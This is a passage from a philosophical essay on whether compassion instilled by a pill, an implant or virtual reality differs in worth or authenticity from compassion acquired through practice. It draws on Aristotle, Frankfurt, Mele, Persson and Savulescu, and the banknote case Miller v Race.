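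The point about helping others undermines the pond example, because taking a longer route to a drowning child does not teach anyone compassion. It does not solve the problem of delay that Gordon and colleagues raised, which is that Alison mistreats people while she improves. Non-consequentialists can also take this problem seriously, because almost every moral view gives some weight to harming other people. But the problem of delay bears on whether Alison should have taken the pill, not on whose trait is worth more.

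Colgrove and colleagues have their own pond example, in which a robot clamps itself to a bystander's neck and moves his limbs to save the child, while feeding his brain the thought that he should help. They say that the bystander has not acted at all. The same would be true of anyone controlled by a device that took over whenever someone needed help. Beth's pill, however, has taken effect before she meets anyone in trouble, and she then acts from her own concern.

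### Practice as a source of knowledge

Aristotle argues that people become just by doing just acts, in the same way that they become builders by building and harpists by playing the harp. Philosophers call this process habituation, which means acquiring a trait by repeatedly acting, with guidance, as someone who has it would.

Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, argues that it is a misreading of Aristotle to treat habituation as mindless drill, which would be a strange way to produce a thoughtful person. Aristotle held that the part of the soul that feels and desires can listen to reason, and that learners need teachers. Vigani observes that if habituation were mechanical, learners would need only people to enforce the rules. Learners also have to come to take pleasure in the right things. Vigani suggests that good habits help people see situations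 correctly, and draws on research into how professional athletes learn to notice what matters in a game.

Julia Annas takes the comparison with crafts further by treating virtue as a practical expertise. In a passage Vigani quotes, she denies that virtue is "a matter of being habituated to routine". Just as a pianist who can only repeat what her teacher played is not an expert, someone who can comfort only the kind of person she has comforted before is not fully compassionate. According to Stichter, Annas also holds that experts can explain and justify their decisions by citing the principles of their skill.

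Stichter doubts that most experts can put what they know into words. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model, a learner driver starts with a fixed rule, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour, then learns to listen to the engine, and eventually changes gear without noticing. Patricia Benner, who applied the model to nursing, quotes a psychiatric nurse with more than 15 years' experience who could tell when a patient was psychotic but did not always know how to justify it to the doctors. If Annas is right, designers of engineered empathy might get much of an expert's knowledge by asking her. But if Stichter is right, experts can't explain a good deal of what they know, and Beth would still be a beginner, though a well-informed one, after a device had taught her every rule in a nursing manual.

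Annas also claims that we cannot understand what virtue is unless we understand how people acquire it. Liu (2026), in *A Developmental Approach to Virtue and Virtue Ethics*, defends this by arguing that virtue involves experiences that people can have only by becoming more virtuous. Stingy people, for instance, cannot fully grasp generosity because they have never felt the joy of giving. The example shows why reading about virtue, which Liu contrasts with cultivating it, is not enough. But a pill that made stingy people enjoy giving would also give them this experience, so the example does not show that they need practice to have it.

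Annas and Zagzebski both apply their views to Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who wakes up generous after ghosts visit him on Christmas Eve. In The Virtue Blog's *Scrooge and Sudden Moral Change*, the philosopher Angela Knobel explains why they think his character could not have changed overnight. Annas allows that Scrooge may have seen the value of virtue that night, but says people need experience to understand what being loyal or brave is. Zagzebski also allows him a sudden insight, but doesn't think it could change his character at once. A virtuous person can tell what to do in situations nobody could have predicted, and this takes "an insight into particulars" that general rules may not capture. She thinks only experience provides this kind of insight. Scrooge can buy his clerk's family a turkey on Christmas morning, but after decades of caring only about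 money, he may have little idea how to help them without humiliating them.

Knobel replies that Scrooge may already have the understanding he needs. The ghosts show him the sister he loved and himself when he was young, and the scenes could not move him as they do if he had entirely lost his old understanding of affection. As a miser, he still understood other people's needs but stopped treating them as reasons to act. Knobel adds that cruelty requires insight too. Ramsay Bolton, a torturer in *Game of Thrones*, lets his captives think they are escaping because he knows that recapture will then hurt them more.

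Knobel gives a good reason to think that character can sometimes change quickly, but not that virtue requires no experience. Scrooge had his experience when he was young. The torturer's insight is only part of what a kind person needs, since he knows how to crush a prisoner's spirits but may not know how to raise them. Still, most adults, like Scrooge, probably have relevant experience already. Beth has spent decades among other people and knows what it is like when someone holds a grudge against her. If a pill made her care about the people she holds grudges against, she could begin using that knowledge at once.

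Sudden conversions may also take longer than they appear to. In *On Radical Moral Change*, Liberti discusses Kristján Kristjánsson's account of abrupt moral conversions, which allows that a person may notice in hindsight a period of gradual preparation. Liberti also quotes Aristotle's remark that a bad man who improves even slightly might eventually change completely, given enough time.

Zagzebski goes further than doubting Scrooge. According to Knobel (2016), in *Insight, Experience, and the Notion of "Infused" Virtue*, she argues that it is logically impossible to acquire a virtue all at once. Knobel thinks the argument rests on important insights about virtue but doesn't establish this conclusion. It shows only that anyone who believes in sudden virtue has to account for certain features of virtue. That seems right. If compassion requires insight into particular people, whoever gives a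 person compassion in an instant must also give her that insight, which is a lot to ask but involves no contradiction.

Suppose a nurse has worked for ten years on an intensive care ward, where she often sits with families after a death. In her first year she relied on rules, such as saying "died" instead of a euphemism. Since then she has learned that a son who keeps asking about the car park may be trying not to collapse, that a daughter who shouts at her is seldom angry with her, and that some widows want to laugh. She can usually tell which of these is happening before she can explain how she knows. She has also learned how her voice and manner affect people, because she has seen them flinch.

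Anyone could teach the general points in an afternoon, but the rest of what the nurse knows is much harder to pass on. Ten years of working with grieving families changed her brain, and it is logically possible for a machine to make the same changes in someone else's. The machine's designers would need to know which changes to make, and if the nurse cannot put much of her knowledge into words, they would probably have to copy it from her or from someone like her. The knowledge would then still come from practice, although not the recipient's own. Some of it would also fit the recipient badly. For example, what a small, soft-spoken woman has learned to do when a man shouts at her may not work for a large man with a loud voice.

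The recipient would also have less reason to trust her instincts. Families have been correcting the experienced nurse for ten years, and she remembers many of her mistakes. A nurse who woke up one morning with the same instincts might be right just as often, but at first she could not tell them from any other strong feeling. She might trust the designers' assurance that her instincts were reliable. Otherwise she would have to practice, acting on them and seeing how people responded.

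The process view's most defensible claim is that a virtuous person's knowledge comes from practice, though it holds up only in a weaker form. The knowledge could conceivably come from another source, but nobody has shown that a drug or a machine can replace practice, and someone who got the knowledge another way would probably still need practice to test it and make it her own. This is a good reason to doubt that any real drug could make a person virtuous. It is no reason to deny that someone who had both the knowledge and the right concern would be virtuous, so it is compatible with origin-independence.

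It also applies much more to skill than to concern. A nurse may care about grieving families on her first day as much as she ever will, and some nurses care less after ten years. If a pill gave Beth concern for the bereaved and nothing else, she would be much like a new nurse. She would want to help, but she would sometimes say the wrong thing and have to learn from people's faces when she had.

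## The view that means matter when they bypass a person's judgement

Some philosophers think it matters whether a person became compassionate through their own judgement, though they don't require compassion to be natural or hard-won. Suppose a woman reads a report on a famine, thinks it over and comes to care about the people in it because she sees reasons to care. The man in Douglas's example, whose television flashes images of poverty too briefly for him to notice, may end up caring just as much. He had a reason for setting up the television, but nothing he understood while watching it made him more sympathetic. On this middle position, his method is suspect even though it involves no drug, while a drug that helped the woman concentrate on her report would be acceptable.

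Defenders of the process view would doubt that an evening's reading could make anyone compassionate, while people who think origin does not matter would call the man's new sympathy as genuine as hers. The middle position allows sudden changes and changes that depend on technology, as long as they involve the person's judgement. Most of its defenders ask which means people may use, or whether a changed trait is really the person's own, so they can accept that someone who used suspect means now has real compassion. They still have to explain what counts as bypassing a person's judgement, and their explanations differ.

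### Direct and indirect, active and passive means

Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?*, start from the common suspicion of anything that works on the brain. They call means indirect if they target the mind, as education and talking therapy do, and direct if they target the brain, as deep brain stimulation does by sending current through implanted electrodes. Neurofeedback, in which people learn to alter their brain activity by watching a display of it, falls between the two. They do not think this distinction matters much in itself, because nobody can change a mind without changing a brain, or the reverse.

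They argue that the real difference is whether the recipient takes part. Active interventions need her psychological effort, while passive ones produce the change without it. A patient with Parkinson's disease has to make an effort to get through surgery and adjust to life afterwards, but the device stops her tremor without her help. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people practise new ways of thinking and reacting, does little for a patient who won't do the exercises. Direct means tend to be passive and indirect means tend to be active, which is why people distrust the direct ones. But this isn't always so, since the flashing television targets the mind and the man watching it is still passive.

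(Other writers use the same words differently. Schaefer, in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, calls an enhancement direct if it aims at particular ideas, motives or behaviour, and indirect if it improves people's reasoning and leaves the conclusions to them. A sermon on charity would be direct for Schaefer and indirect for Focquaert and Schermer.)

Focquaert and Schermer think taking part matters partly because it gives people control. After a few weeks of therapy for her temper, a woman may decide that being calmer is worthwhile because it keeps her out of trouble, or she may feel that she is losing a spontaneity she valued. She can stop, or accept some changes and reject others. She could not choose among the changes this way if a device were altering her brain, and the device would work even if she had never agreed to it.

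They also worry that people may not notice a passive change. They describe a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became euphoric and uninhibited after deep brain stimulation. He spent huge amounts of his savings on clothes and parties, took out several mortgages to buy houses, and got into car accidents. While the stimulation was on, he denied that his personality had changed. When doctors turned it off, his motor symptoms came back and he admitted that his judgement had been impaired. The stimulation had affected the judgement he needed to assess it. Nobody had been trying to improve his character, but an attempt to do so could go wrong in the same way. A device might make a woman so trusting that she was easy to cheat, and she might sincerely report that she had become a nicer person.

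Focquaert and Schermer would allow passive means if the person gives informed consent, knows beforehand that her family may notice changes she misses, and has counselling afterwards to help her decide what she thinks of the changes.

Gaus (2015), in *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement*, doubts that ordinary moral education would pass their test, because children learn from role models without knowing that anyone is trying to improve them, and so cannot refuse. If active participation means knowingly taking part, then most moral education is passive, and if it doesn't, participation gives people no real control. Gaus also questions the advantage of changing gradually. By the tenth week of therapy, the first nine weeks have already changed the person who is deciding whether to go on. Someone who agrees to everything in advance at least decides before any of it has changed her.

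In their reply, Focquaert and Schermer deny that effective moral education is passive, since people cannot improve their moral reasoning without paying attention. They grant that indirect methods can also be used on people who have not consented, and claim only that passive methods make this risk greater. Their reply is a good answer about moral reasoning, which is a skill, but it is less convincing about concern, which children seem to pick up largely from being loved and watching others be kind, long before they can reflect on it.

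Effort is a poor guide to whether someone has used their judgement. A recruit may work hard at drill and be changed in ways he never thinks about, while a reader may be persuaded by a single page with hardly any effort. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer*, Elizabeth Shaw suggests that what matters is whether people have a chance to reflect rationally on the intervention, not whether they are active. Christoph Bublitz adds that they can reflect on the effects of a drug just as well as on the effects of therapy. Shaw's version fits the middle position better because it makes reflection the test and treats effort as at most a sign of it.

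Neil Levy's parity principle rules out any test based on the means. In a seminar on cognitive enhancement, Levy defended it against Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who claim that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities, leaving them with mental states that they control less and that reflect less of who they are. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because if an intervention leaves someone with less control over her feelings, that is one of its effects, and Levy can object to it as strongly as Bublitz and Merkel do.

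### Reading Tolstoy and taking a pill

Drugs that act on the emotions raise a more specific worry. The bioethicist Fabrice Jotterand argued in 2011, in a passage that Gordon and colleagues quote, that manipulating moral emotions might change a person's behaviour but would not provide any content, such as norms or values, to guide it. Suppose a drug doubles a doctor's sympathy. He now feels more for a child who is afraid of a needle and for an addict who begs for another prescription. The extra sympathy does not help him see that he should go ahead with the injection and refuse the prescription.

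Robert Sparrow made a similar point in 2014 with a comparison that other writers have taken up. He wrote that someone who reads Tolstoy arguably learns reasons to be less judgmental, while someone who takes a pill "has merely caused their sentiments to alter". A reader of *Anna Karenina* might at first despise Anna for leaving her husband, then come to see how few choices she had. The reader can explain what changed her mind, and she may think of Anna when a neighbour's marriage breaks up. A friend who thinks she has become too lenient can argue with her. If a pill had made her less judgmental, she could describe the change in her feelings but give no reasons for it.

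Brian Earp, one of Gordon's co-authors, had replied in earlier work by imagining someone who takes a pill while reading Tolstoy. The pill would put her in a state of mind in which the novel's moral lessons were "more apparent or more compelling". She would still have to read the book and think about it, and the reasons would still come from Tolstoy.

Gordon and colleagues turn this reply into a general distinction. Determinative means produce a moral change by themselves, without the person's reflection or effort, as Beth's pill does. Facilitative means help a person improve through her own reflection and practice. One of their examples is the "Socratic" AI assistant proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, which would ask users questions, give them information and point out flaws in their arguments, but leave the decision to them. Another is the use of psychedelic drugs in a supportive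 setting. In a trial that used psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, to help people give up smoking, one participant described thinking about how smoking harms other people's health. Another did not think the drug had changed her values, and said she had "just remembered more of them". These are selected quotations from a single study, as Gordon and colleagues point out, but they describe people thinking about reasons.

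Earp's two adjectives could describe quite different pills. A pill that made the lessons of *Anna Karenina* more apparent would help a reader notice what is in the book. One that only made them more compelling might make anything she read more compelling, including a racist pamphlet. Gordon and colleagues cite a paper by Brian Pace and Neşe Devenot on people who kept their authoritarian views after taking psychedelics, or became radicalised. Pace and Devenot suggest that the drugs may amplify whatever the person and the setting supply. Gordon and colleagues rightly take this as support for calling the drugs facilitative, since the drugs do not push everyone towards the same values. But it also implies that facilitative means can lead people astray. A person therefore has to take part in her own change and also remain at least as able as before to tell good reasons from bad ones.

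A determinative change can also improve someone's judgement. An anonymous reviewer of Gordon and colleagues' paper pointed out that quick-tempered people find it hard to think about moral reasons while they are angry. A drug that simply calmed them would give them time to think. Gordon and colleagues discuss a person with ADHD whose violent outbursts become less frequent on Ritalin, which lets him consider the consequences of his actions. They answer that the calm itself is determinative, but that he can go on to improve in other ways through his own reflection, so the same treatment can also be facilitative.

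Focquaert and Schermer make a related distinction between moral enhancement and behaviour control. Making a psychopath more fearful might stop him from hurting people, but they call this behaviour control if he still doesn't understand why hurting people is wrong. They would count a drug that reduced impulsiveness as moral enhancement if it helped someone who already knew right from wrong to act on that knowledge.

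The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who have long argued for research into biomedical moral enhancement, deny that a drug to increase sympathy would have to bypass reasoning. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they point out that sympathy is always a response to something, such as a person's suffering. Strengthening the capacity for sympathy means making people feel more of it when they have reason to, which a drug could not do if it clouded their awareness of suffering.

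Beth's compassion works like this after she takes the pill, and she could still decide that her friend needed to be left alone. It doesn't follow that reasons gave her the compassion. A man with new glasses can read road signs and act on them, even though his optician didn't improve his sight by reasoning with him. A person can therefore use her judgement fully after a change that bypassed it. Sparrow's complaint is about how the change came about. It would be much more serious if the change left a person unable to act on her own judgement.

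### The freedom to do wrong

The philosopher John Harris fears that moral enhancement might bypass a person's judgement. He argues that people must have what he calls the freedom to fall, a phrase that recalls Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings free to disobey him. *Can We Biotechnologically Construct a Morally Better Human?* (Eberl and Ajibola, 2025) quotes Harris as writing that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He objects to interventions that make it impossible to act badly, not to moral enhancement as such, and he recommends education and better reasoning.

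No existing drug does this, but Persson and Savulescu have imagined a computer that would. Their God Machine monitors everyone's mind and can change anyone's mental state within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape, and ignores lesser ones such as petty theft and tax evasion. When someone is about to decide on a grossly immoral act, or has just decided, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea.

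Most people never try to murder anyone, so the machine would never interfere with them. Persson and Savulescu think these people would deserve no less praise for their restraint, even though they could not have done otherwise. They rely on an argument Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Imagine a woman decides to do the right thing after weighing the reasons. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced the same decision on her if she had been about to choose wrongly. The mechanism was never triggered, so she acted for the same reasons as anyone else would, and it is hard to see why its presence should count against her. Harris compares her to a man sitting in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Harris says the man is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that he can't leave, but they say he stays freely if he stays because he wants to.

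Their reply is convincing about people whose minds the machine leaves alone, but not about the would-be murderer. He gives up his plan without seeing any reason to, and he could not truthfully explain why he did. His judgement played no part in the change, and he is no better a person than before. Persson and Savulescu would probably accept this, since they hold that Frankfurt's mechanism doesn't improve anyone's motives and so isn't moral enhancement. They defend the God Machine for the sake of the victims, arguing that the freedom to torture a child is worth almost nothing compared with the harm to the child.

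Another objection, mentioned in the abstract of *Objections to the God machine thought experiment*, is that people seem unable to give themselves or anyone else warranted praise for refraining from terrible acts, presumably because nobody could tell whether the machine had stepped in. Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that the machine would make people unfree even if they never triggered it. He borrows Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being under someone else's power, so the slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order. Persson and Savulescu answer Harris's own comparison with slavery by saying that the machine, like the law, would restrict people only slightly. That does not answer Sparrow, whose objection concerns who holds the power, not how often they use it. Persson and Savulescu do suggest that an elected assembly could review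 what the machine prevents, but they would also have the machine stop the assembly from ever permitting torture.

None of this counts against Beth, whose pill makes her much less likely to want to snub her friend but doesn't stop her from doing so. Persson and Savulescu believe that women in general have a greater capacity for sympathy than men, and they observe that nobody thinks women are less free as a result. Harris agrees that women are not less free. More sympathy does not in itself make anyone less free, so Harris's objection applies to machines that control people's decisions and not to changes in what people care about.

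### Whose compassion is it?

Beth might be free to act as she likes and still wonder whether her new compassion is really hers. Frankfurt gives an internalist answer to questions like this, and Alfred Mele gives an externalist one.

Frankfurt's structural answer depends on how a person's motives fit together now. In a 1971 paper, he distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that desire. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes that the craving did not move him, so in a sense the craving isn't his own. On Frankfurt's account, a motive is a person's own if he now endorses it, however he came to have it.

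Mele thinks that whether a motive is a person's own depends on its history. It is not their own if someone implanted it in a way that bypassed their control over their values, such as their ability to weigh a value and accept or reject it. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagines a dean who wants an easygoing philosopher to work harder. The dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give her the values of her most industrious colleague. The two philosophers now care about their work in the same way, but Mele thinks that only the colleague's devotion is her own.

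Suppose Daniel cares very little about anyone outside his family. While he sleeps, someone secretly implants a device in his brain that makes him compassionate. On his way to work the next morning, he finds an elderly neighbour locked out of her house, and he misses his train to wait with her for the locksmith. He notices he would not have done this the day before. In the evening he learns about the implant. He is furious with whoever put it there, but he thinks about his new concern for other people, approves of it, and decides to keep it.

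On Frankfurt's account, Daniel's compassion is his own. He is moved by concern for his neighbour and wants to be moved by it, and his anger about the operation does not change that. But the device may also have implanted his approval, in which case his approval is little evidence that the compassion is his own. The same person could have made Daniel cruel and happy to be cruel, and Frankfurt would have to say that the cruelty was Daniel's own. Frankfurt accepted this because he thought that circumstances outside our control shape all of us anyway, but many people will find it hard to agree.

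Focquaert and Schermer similarly fear that passive means may lead people to accept traits they would have rejected beforehand. Gaus replies that people can notice how much they have changed by remembering how they used to behave. Daniel does remember walking past neighbours in trouble. But if the device has also changed the standards by which he judges his old behaviour, he can know from memory that he has changed without knowing whether he would have agreed to the change.

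On Mele's account, the compassion is not Daniel's own, at least on the first morning, because someone overrode his control over what he values. This explains why Daniel feels wronged, and why he might wonder who was really being kind to his neighbour. The difficulty for Mele is that if Daniel's sister learned kindness from their parents before she could question it, her compassion might seem to be no more her own than his is.

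Mele's defenders can reply that small children do not yet have much control over their values, so their parents have little to bypass, whereas Daniel did have that control and someone bypassed it. This difference is real, but if the same person had implanted the same device when Daniel was two, there would have been almost no control to bypass, and his compassion would apparently have been his own. Few people will want to say that implanting values is acceptable if it is done early enough. A defender could add that children must grow up able to question what their parents taught them. That seems right, but then a value is a person's own because they can question it, and Daniel may be able to question his. If he can still ask whether his compassion is leading him astray, and change his mind when it is, the implanted compassion could become his own over time.

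David DeGrazia proposes a test that combines the two approaches. As Focquaert and Schermer explain it, a new trait becomes truly part of a person if she identifies with both the trait and the way it came about. Daniel fails this test because he objects to the operation, while Beth passes if she is content to have taken a pill. But the test looks too strict. A woman may have become compassionate because her classmates bullied her for years. She will never approve of the bullying, but it would be strange to tell her that her compassion is not her own.

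Erler (2013), in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, finds that accounts based on self-creation cannot deal with certain cases, and develops an alternative based on a true self that people discover rather than create. On such a view, Daniel's earlier life matters differently, because if he was a tender-hearted boy who hardened in a brutal job, the implant may have given him back something he had lost. The smoker who said that she had remembered her values was describing such a change. Erler concludes that enhancing one's personality can threaten authenticity but does not always do so.

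These questions are mostly about motivation. If the device had only taught Daniel to read faces, he would still be angry about the operation, but he would hardly wonder whose skill he was using. He could choose not to use the skill, but his concern affects what he wants to do.

Mele's account also makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, so his reason for denying that Daniel's compassion is his own does not apply to Beth. Eberl and Ajibola find the most promise in interventions for weakness of will, the failure to do what one believes one should. They think that some biotechnological methods could help by bringing people's desires into line with the desires they want to have, and that this need not undermine their autonomy or authenticity. Douglas's man with the television, who already believed that he should care more, is in roughly this position. His judgement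 played no part in how the images changed him, but he had used it to decide that they should. That makes his sympathy much easier to regard as his own than Daniel's on the first morning.

### Does virtual reality bypass judgement?

Virtual reality is a useful test because it can affect people strongly without drugs or surgery. The user wears a headset that shows her a three-dimensional world. According to Rueda (2023), in *Doing Good with Virtual Reality*, she may feel that she is really there, and even that a computer-generated character's body is her own.

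Zahiu and colleagues argued in 2023 that training empathy in this way can leave a person's reflection intact. As Gordon and colleagues report, Zahiu and colleagues distinguish bounded empathy, which humans inherited from evolution, from reflective empathy, in which a person deliberately imagines someone else's situation, using reasoning and moral understanding. Reflective empathy needs vivid material, and many people find it hard to imagine a life very different from their own. Virtual reality can supply sights and sounds they would otherwise have to make up. On this account, the headset is a facilitative means, much like a novel, because nothing in the simulation forces users to feel more empathy, and afterwards they can think about what they saw and discuss it.

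Ramirez, Elliott and Milam are much less optimistic in *What it's like to be a _____*. They discuss simulations such as *Becoming Homeless* and *1000 Cut Journey*, in which the user experiences racism as a Black man. They argue that it is almost always unethical to make simulations that try to change people's behaviour by showing them what it is like to be someone else, because it is almost always impossible to show them that. A user of *Becoming Homeless* has not been through months of bad sleep, and she knows that she can take off the headset and go home. What homelessness is like also depends on a person's sex, race, health and much else, and these factors affect one another. The user may still believe afterwards that she knows what it is like, and rely on that belief when she thinks about housing policy.

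Ramirez and colleagues treat these simulations as nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them or changing their incentives. Some nudges, such as nutrition labels, work by giving people information. Ramirez and colleagues imagine labels that overstate the calories in unhealthy food and understate them in healthy food. Shoppers would know the labels were meant to influence them, but not that the figures were false. Shoppers who ended up eating better would still have been manipulated. Ramirez and colleagues think empathy simulations mislead people in much the same way.

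Zahiu and colleagues could be right that users go on reflecting even if Ramirez and colleagues are right that the simulations deceive them. The shoppers reading the false labels also use their judgement when they compare the figures and choose sensibly, but they still go wrong because someone has lied to them. So the middle position can't be only about bypassing judgement, since giving people false evidence also interferes with it.

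Novels can mislead too, and some readers of *Anna Karenina* probably think they know more about nineteenth-century Russia than they do. But readers can see that they are holding a book. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a realistic first-person simulation can lead users to treat it momentarily as if it were happening. That makes the simulation easier to mistake for knowledge than a novel is.

How far the objection applies depends on what the makers promise. They could tell users that the simulation shows a few events that might happen to a homeless person and leaves out most of what makes homelessness hard. Such a warning would be more honest, though a vivid experience may still leave people overconfident. Ramirez and colleagues would prefer simulations that aim at sympathy for other people and don't claim to let users become them. *Clouds Over Sidra*, which seats the viewer beside a refugee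 rather than in her place, seems closer to what they want.

Their objection also applies more to understanding than to concern. A woman might take off the headset caring more about homeless people, and her concern could be genuine, since homeless people do suffer. But she might understand them less well than she thinks. If she then decided what a man in a shelter needed without asking him, she would have failed in cognitive empathy, however much she cared.

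Virtual reality may also change people in ways they don't notice. Rueda describes how taking on a different virtual body can influence behaviour, sometimes even after the person leaves the simulation, and reports that researchers disagree about whether the changes in attitude that follow have anything to do with empathy. If these changes come from the illusion of having another body, and not from anything the user understood, she is passive in Focquaert and Schermer's sense, even if she spent the whole session walking around and making choices. The same headset could therefore support one user's reflection and bypass another's, depending on the simulation and how it works. A user has a better chance of using her judgement if someone tells her afterwards what the simulation was designed to do and which parts were invented, and if she then talks to people who have been homeless.

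## Does the comparison with money hold?

People who think a trait's origin does not matter can argue from a comparison with money. Equal sums buy the same things, wherever they came from. If moral traits are like money in this respect, and Beth's compassion equals Alison's, then it is worth as much.

An argument from analogy works only if the two things are alike in whatever explains the conclusion. A shopkeeper ignores the source of a hundred-dollar note because she expects her supplier to accept it, and the supplier expects the same of the next person. None of them wants the note for its own sake. Beth's grieving friend wants her company and concern for himself, not to pass on to someone else. If he also has no reason to ask where her concern came from, the explanation must be different from the shopkeeper's.

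### Five ways to get a hundred dollars

Suppose five people each take a hundred dollars to the same shop. One earned the money, one inherited it, one won it in a raffle, one stole it, and one forged it. If the cashier notices nothing wrong, they can all buy the same groceries.

They differ in other ways. The pickpocket's money is real, but he has no right to it. The forger's note isn't money, and he won't be able to spend it once somebody looks at it closely. A cashier also can't tell how sensibly each of them handles money, since the raffle winner may be careful and the cleaner reckless.

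The source of real money makes no difference to what it buys, but source does affect who is entitled to the money and determines whether a banknote is real or forged. What money buys corresponds to what a person's compassion does for someone who is suffering. Entitlement corresponds roughly to whether the compassion is the person's own, forgery to fake compassion, and sensible spending to good judgement in acting on compassion.

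### What it buys

The comparison with money is strongest when applied to the help a person gives. Beth's friend needs someone to sit with him, notice that he hasn't eaten and keep visiting after the funeral. The help he receives is the same however Beth became the sort of person who gives it.

Even with money, people let the source affect their estimate of its value. The Conversation's *Bad deeds damage the value of money* describes research by Jennifer Stellar and Robb Willer, who found that people think morally tainted money has less value and will buy less. The evidence includes an experiment with 59 people and a raffle for $50, also reported in Anwar's (2013) *People care about source of money, attach less value to 'tainted' wealth*. The belief about buying power is false, since a tainted $50 buys as much as a clean $50. A reader who hears about the pill may similarly underrate what Beth's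 compassion would do for her friend.

However, most people want money only for what it buys, while they want more from compassion than the help it brings. A company could send the bereaved trained visitors who bring soup, remember the dead person's name, stay as long as anyone likes and feel nothing. A client who found this out might think he had missed something, even though he got every service he needed, because he had wanted somebody to care about him. Beth does care, so her friend gets that too. But the comparison with money cannot explain why her caring is worth having, because what people want from money doesn't depend on anyone's feelings towards them.

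### Who is entitled to it

Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine, also proposed a theory of justice in which entitlement depends on history. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it, and to what they received by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. He contrasted this with principles based only on who has what now. On Nozick's theory, two towns could have the same distribution of wealth, but it could be just in one and unjust in the other because it resulted from robbery. Money is therefore an odd example for showing that the past doesn't matter.

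Nozick's theory is still fairly favorable to Beth, because it separates being entitled to something from deserving it. The nephew is entitled to his aunt's money though he did nothing to deserve it, and Nozick thought the same about natural talents. Beth was free to take the pill and took nothing from anyone else, so her claim to her compassion looks at least as good as the nephew's claim to his inheritance, however little praise she deserves.

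Theft has no close counterpart in empathy. A pickpocket takes money from someone else, but Beth's compassion doesn't leave anyone with less. If she had stolen the pill from a pharmacy, she would owe the pharmacist the price of the pill, not any compassion. Daniel, whose implant made him compassionate while he slept, is the victim in his case. He is a little like a man who wakes up to find that a burglar has left a hundred dollars on the kitchen table. But the man can leave the money there, while Daniel's new concern affects what he wants to do with everything else he has.

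A famous English case seems to support the comparison better. *From contracts to money* (2006), a blog post, reprints much of the judgment. On 11 December 1756, William Finney posted a Bank of England note for £21 10s to Chipping Norton, and a robber took it from the mail that night. The next day an innkeeper called Miller, who knew nothing about the robbery, accepted the note in the ordinary course of business from someone who looked like a gentleman. Finney had the Bank stop payment. When Miller presented the note, a clerk called Race refused to pay it or give it back, and Miller sued him.

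The clerk's barrister argued that the note still belonged to Finney, since a robber could not give Miller a right he did not have himself. Lord Mansfield, giving the court's decision for Miller in 1758, replied that this argument treated banknotes like goods, when people accept them as cash "by the general consent of mankind". He said trade would suffer if everyone who took a note had to worry about its past.

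Mansfield's rule is narrower than the slogan that money has no history. According to a summary of *Miller v Race*, the owner of stolen money can sue to recover it until someone honestly accepts it in exchange for something of value. Finney could therefore have recovered the note while the robber still had it, but not from the innkeeper, who had accepted it honestly and for value. Mansfield added that any collusion with the robber would have changed the result, and that a note for £1,000 might have looked suspicious.

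In Beth's story, the person most like the innkeeper is her friend, who accepts her soup in good faith and doesn't need to investigate her past first. But the dispute is about Beth, who acquired the compassion, and the rule in *Miller v Race* doesn't protect the thief who took the money.

The rule for money is an exception in property law. *Murray v. Lardner* (1864), a U.S. Supreme Court decision that treats *Miller v Race* as the leading case, explains that a seller generally cannot pass on a better right to property than the seller has. Someone who honestly buys a stolen horse may therefore have to give it back. Courts exempted banknotes and similar paper for the sake of commerce. Because people deliberately made money an exception, it would be rash to draw a general lesson from it about whether origins matter.

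### Whether it is real

Critics of engineered empathy can use forgery to turn the comparison against Beth. Harry Frankfurt remarks in *On Bullshit* that a counterfeit need not be inferior to the real thing in any way except that it isn't genuine, and that its fault lies in how it was made. With the right paper, ink and plates, a forger could produce a note that no laboratory could distinguish from a genuine one, and it would still be a forgery because the central bank did not issue it. Like "sunburn", the word "counterfeit" applies to a thing because of its past.

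The law protects people who innocently receive stolen money much more than those who innocently receive forgeries. Miller recovered the value of a stolen note because the note was real. A forged note would not have been money, even if he had accepted it honestly.

The comparison likens Beth to someone who came by real money in an unusual way, such as the nephew or the raffle winner. But they received existing notes that a bank had properly issued, whereas the pill produced new compassion in Beth rather than transferring it from someone else. She might therefore seem more like the forger, who makes in an evening what other people work for.

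The strength of this objection depends on why a banknote's origin matters. In Miller's day a note was the Bank of England's promise to pay whoever held it, and a forged note was worthless because the Bank had promised nothing. Restricting who may print notes also keeps them scarce. If anyone could print them, they would soon buy very little. Compassion is not a promise by an issuer, and it doesn't lose its value when more people have it. It is more like insulin. Engineered bacteria make most of the insulin that diabetics inject, and it is real insulin because of its structure and what it does in the body. To show that Beth's compassion is counterfeit, a critic would have to say what corresponds to the central bank. The obvious answer is practice, but that only restates the process view, and the comparison with banknotes gives no independent reason to accept it.

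Frankfurt's remark does apply to empathy in another way. He was writing about people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. Their talk may happen to be true, just as a forged note may be flawless, but it is phoney because of the indifference behind it. Sympathetic words can be phoney in the same way. A call-centre worker and a sister may offer condolences in identical words, although only the sister means them. (Kant was more forgiving about polite pretence, which he compared to small change that people may eventually exchange for gold.)

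In this version of the comparison, the kind words are the banknotes and concern is the bank that issues them. Beth's words are genuine because she says them out of concern for her friend. Asking how she came to have that concern is like asking how the bank got started. A bank that opened yesterday can issue good notes if it has the money to honour them.

### How well its holder handles it

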